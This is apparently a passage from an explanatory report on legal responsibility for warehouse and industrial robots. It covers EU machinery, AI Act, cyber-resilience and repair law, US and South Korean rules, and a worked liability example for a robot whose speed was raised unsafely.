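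EU repair law is stricter about locks but does not cover industrial machines. Directive 2024/1799, which member states had to apply from July 2026, forbids manufacturers to impede repairs through contract terms, hardware or software unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. It protects consumers and applies to listed products such as washing machines, refrigerators and phones. Newag, which builds trains, complains that its critics treat it like a maker of such appliances. Under current law, a household has clearer protection against a repair lock on its washing machine than a warehouse has against one on a robot.

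Legislators could extend this protection to professional equipment. Colorado has done so for farm machinery, requiring manufacturers since 2024 to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, software and tools.

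## What does the law require, and who answers for a failure?

European machinery law mainly binds whoever designs, sells or alters a machine, while American workplace law mainly binds the employer who uses it. Makers follow the European Union's 2006 directive until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027.

The date applies to each machine, not to the model. Suppose the example warehouse bought its dozen mobile robots in 2025 and receives a thirteenth of the same model in February 2027. The older robots stay under the directive. The new one must meet the Regulation, unless its maker had supplied it to a dealer in the EU before the deadline. The new robot may therefore have to record changes to its software, while the identical-looking older ones do not.

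A maker remains responsible for a machine that meets every requirement. If the machine still endangers people, EU law requires national authorities to make the responsible company remove the risk, or withdraw or recall the machine. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

### Why machinery left most of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component of a product that must, under product law, be assessed by an outside body. An AI system that detects people for a robot could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

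The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed most of this overlap. It exempts machinery from nearly all the AI Act's high-risk duties and obliges the Commission to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents.

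For now, makers must meet Annex III as it stands, including its rules for control systems that keep learning. Until machinery standards for AI exist, they may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk AI complies. But those standards are also late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

The change was meant to avoid double assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a maker should no longer need one assessment of an AI safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. Overlap with industrial laws was a main point of disagreement in the negotiations, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

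The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that workers now face a gap in protection. In a Social Europe article, it describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one, and that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

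The move delays protection less than this suggests, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products from August 2027 to August 2028. The forklift driver would have waited until then anyway. Workers lose a year of protection because of the postponement, and will lose more only if the Commission misses its deadline or leaves out some of the protections.

The list of rules that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires a company using a high-risk system to suspend it if it presents a risk. The omission is understandable because machinery law addresses makers, but it means that a warehouse's duty to take a dangerous AI system out of use will rest on general workplace law.

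ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people, and components whose failure endangers people, so an emergency brake should still qualify. It is less clear whether a camera that its maker sells for smoother driving would qualify, because the EU says that systems meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience have no safety function.

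### When may a maker assess its own machine?

For most machines, the maker checks compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. For these, the maker may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I | A mobile robot with conventional safety functions | The maker |
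| Listed in Part B | A laser scanner that detects people, or a safety controller | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Listed in Part A | A safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the new cybersecurity requirements may mean that a notified body, an independent assessor, has to examine a product if no suitable harmonised standard applies. A laser scanner could therefore need an outside examination in January 2027 even though the way it detects people has not changed. EN 50742, which would fill this gap, was due for publication in October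 2026, but makers cannot rely on it to avoid that examination until the Commission has also cited it.

Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. A maker can add a supplementary certificate that covers only cybersecurity, AI or both, so it does not have to repeat tests of an unchanged device.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) state that if a machine contains a learned safety system, the notified body examines only that embedded system. This keeps the work manageable, but it can mean that different parties assess properties that have to match. If a notified body confirms that a camera reliably detects people at 1.5 metres, the robot's maker, who assesses the rest of the machine, still has to show that the robot stops within that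 distance with its heaviest load.

Whether an outside examination is mandatory also depends on whether the undefined term "self-evolving" covers models that stop learning before the sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, says most AI in use is of this kind. If the term excludes such models, a maker might avoid the examination by freezing a person-detection model before selling it. The AI requirements due in 2028 might then not apply to the model either, since an AI safety component counts as high-risk only where product law requires outside assessment. This would be a poor result, because frozen and learning models can both miss a person lying on the floor.

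Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission published a provisional chapter on cybersecurity in November 2026, but that the drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Manufacturers who are unsure would do best to involve a notified body early, because evidence about training and testing is much harder to add once the design is finished.

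Several industry associations asked for outside assessment of AI to start at least 24 months after the guidance on it was complete, and for the cybersecurity rules to wait until December 2027. Because the guidance was still unfinished in November 2026, their proposal would have delayed outside assessment until at least late 2028. ETUC strongly opposed the request. In April, the Commission did not expect a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

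### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

A warehouse or integrator can take on a manufacturer's duties without building anything from scratch. The usual trigger is a "substantial modification", which the Regulation defines by several conditions that must all hold:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
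- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose the warehouse fits a taller lifting mast to a mobile robot, which then needs a counterweight to stop it tipping over. If the maker did not plan for this change, it is a substantial modification because it creates a risk that requires a new stability measure. Replacing a worn motor with an identical one is not a substantial modification.

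Whoever makes the modification must then assess the risks, compile the technical documents, complete the right conformity assessment and declare that the machine complies, as a manufacturer must before a sale. In a linked installation, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects, so adding a second robot arm does not necessarily require reassessing every conveyor.

The definition may not cover a technician's decision to shrink a scanner's stop zone, even though this makes the robot more dangerous, because the remedy is to restore the old setting, not to add a protective device. The technician's employer may therefore not become a manufacturer, however reckless the change, but would still have to answer for the change under workplace safety law.

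An integrator is often a manufacturer from the start. The stacking arm, conveyor, fence and safety controller work together as one installation, which the Regulation treats as a single machine. The company that combines them and sells the result under its name must assess the whole installation. A warehouse that builds the cell for its own use is the manufacturer. A dealer takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells a machine under its own brand or alters it in a way that might affect compliance, which is a lower threshold than for users.

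### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include nearly all connected machines. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026), its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and its full requirements for new products start on 11 December 2027.

Makers must already report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products sold years ago. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the robots' maker learns on a Friday afternoon that an intruder is using a flaw in its maintenance software, the early warning is due on Saturday and the fuller notification on Monday, so a small company needs someone who can send a report at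 the weekend. The maker must also inform affected users, so that a warehouse can close its connection to the maker.

The Machinery Regulation, not this duty, covers an ordinary bug that makes a scanner miss people. A maker with reason to believe that a machine fails the Regulation's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the machine endangers anyone. The Regulation does not expressly require the maker to warn every site directly, so a buyer should require this in the contract.

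From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers of new products to build in security and supply security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. This gives owners some protection if a vendor loses interest in a product. The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules start almost eleven months earlier but cover only risks to safety, so the theft of production data alone falls under the Cyber Resilience Act.

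### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal approval procedure for industrial robots like the European one, and OSHA has no standard specific to them. OSHA relies partly on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It also enforces rules on guarding and lockout.

The lockout rule applies when an unexpected start or stored energy could injure someone servicing a machine. The employer needs a written programme, trained staff and regular inspections. Minor servicing during normal production is exempt if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production and other measures protect people effectively. This exemption would hardly fit the Alabama robot cell, where several people went inside without effective protection to find a fault, although an employer may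 want to use it for every jam that workers clear.

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version of the international robot standard ISO 10218. It is voluntary, so an employer who ignores it does not directly break a rule. The employer still takes a legal risk, because OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

The American AI measures of 2026 do little about factory robots. Perez describes a June executive order that provides for voluntary government access to the most advanced AI models, and state laws that require reports, assessments or disclosure. A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, but Congress had not passed a law on stopping AI systems by October. OSHA and its state counterparts matter far more when a warehouse robot is dangerous.

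South Korea, which has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, has a law on emergency shutdown. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution is built to use it. An order from a ministry would also come too late to stop a robot that is about to hit someone.

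South Korea's AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign human oversight. The science and technology minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Penalties for individual managers probably matter more to a factory. Since 2022, a business owner or senior manager whose neglect of safety duties leads to a worker's death can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won.

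### Few AI laws require a stop

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, a California transparency law, two Chinese measures, two South Korean Acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, the older South Korean Act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

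The survey excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities where AI is now used. It excludes machinery law for the same reason, so the low count does not mean that factory robots have no binding stop requirements. The Machinery Regulation is in some ways more complete than the AI laws, since it covers restarting as well as stopping. It also applies whether or not a machine uses AI, so an injured worker does not have to argue about what counts as AI.

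### Who answers for one accident?

Suppose the overnight speed increase from the first example happens to the thirteenth robot in April 2027. At the shift leader's request, an independent service firm connects remotely and raises the top speed from 1.2 to 1.8 metres per second, but nobody enlarges the 1.5-metre stop zone or tests the brakes. The next morning, the robot detects a picker standing in the aisle. It covers 0.54 of the 1.5 metres before its brakes act, and hits the picker at

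*v = √(1.8² − 2 × 1 × 0.96) ≈ 1.15 m/s*

and breaks the picker's leg.

| Party | What it did | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Built a safety controller that accepted a speed too high for its stop zone | Shared |
| Integrator | Set the zone correctly and stated in the handover documents that it was valid only up to 1.2 m/s | None on these facts |
| Site operator | Requested and approved the change without a risk assessment or a test | Major |
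| Remote service firm | Changed a safety setting without reading the handover documents | Major |

The service firm and the site bear most of the responsibility, because either could have prevented the accident by comparing two numbers. The firm's expertise does not excuse the site, because the site controlled the aisle and could have kept people out until someone had tested the robot.

Makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a warehouse will want faster robots. This weakens the defence the maker will raise, that others misused its product. The controller could have rejected the new speed or enlarged the stop zone to match it. If the maker had built in such a check and the service firm had disabled it, the maker would have a much better defence.

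The integrator would share responsibility if its documents had not recorded the speed limit for the stop zone, because the service firm would then have had no simple way to discover the problem.

The change was probably not a substantial modification, because a longer stop zone on the existing scanner would have been enough. If that scanner could not have covered the longer distance and the robot had needed a second scanner connected to its safety controller, whoever carried out the change would have taken on the manufacturer's duties. The Regulation does not make clear whether that would be the firm that entered the new speed or the site that ordered it, so their contract should settle who prepares the assessment.

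The picker can claim compensation without first sorting all this out. The EU's new product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they cover this robot. The picker can claim from the maker without proving negligence, but has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the picker can recover the full amount from any of them. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence such as the record of the speed change. Schroeder and colleagues write that a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can affect whether a court finds a connected product defective, which would matter if an intruder had changed the speed.

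In the United States, OSHA would look first at the warehouse, because it employs the picker. Workers' compensation would normally pay for treatment and part of the lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the picker usually could not sue the warehouse, but could still sue the maker and the service firm under state law. The maker might then pay a large share of the damages even though the warehouse had asked for the faster robot.
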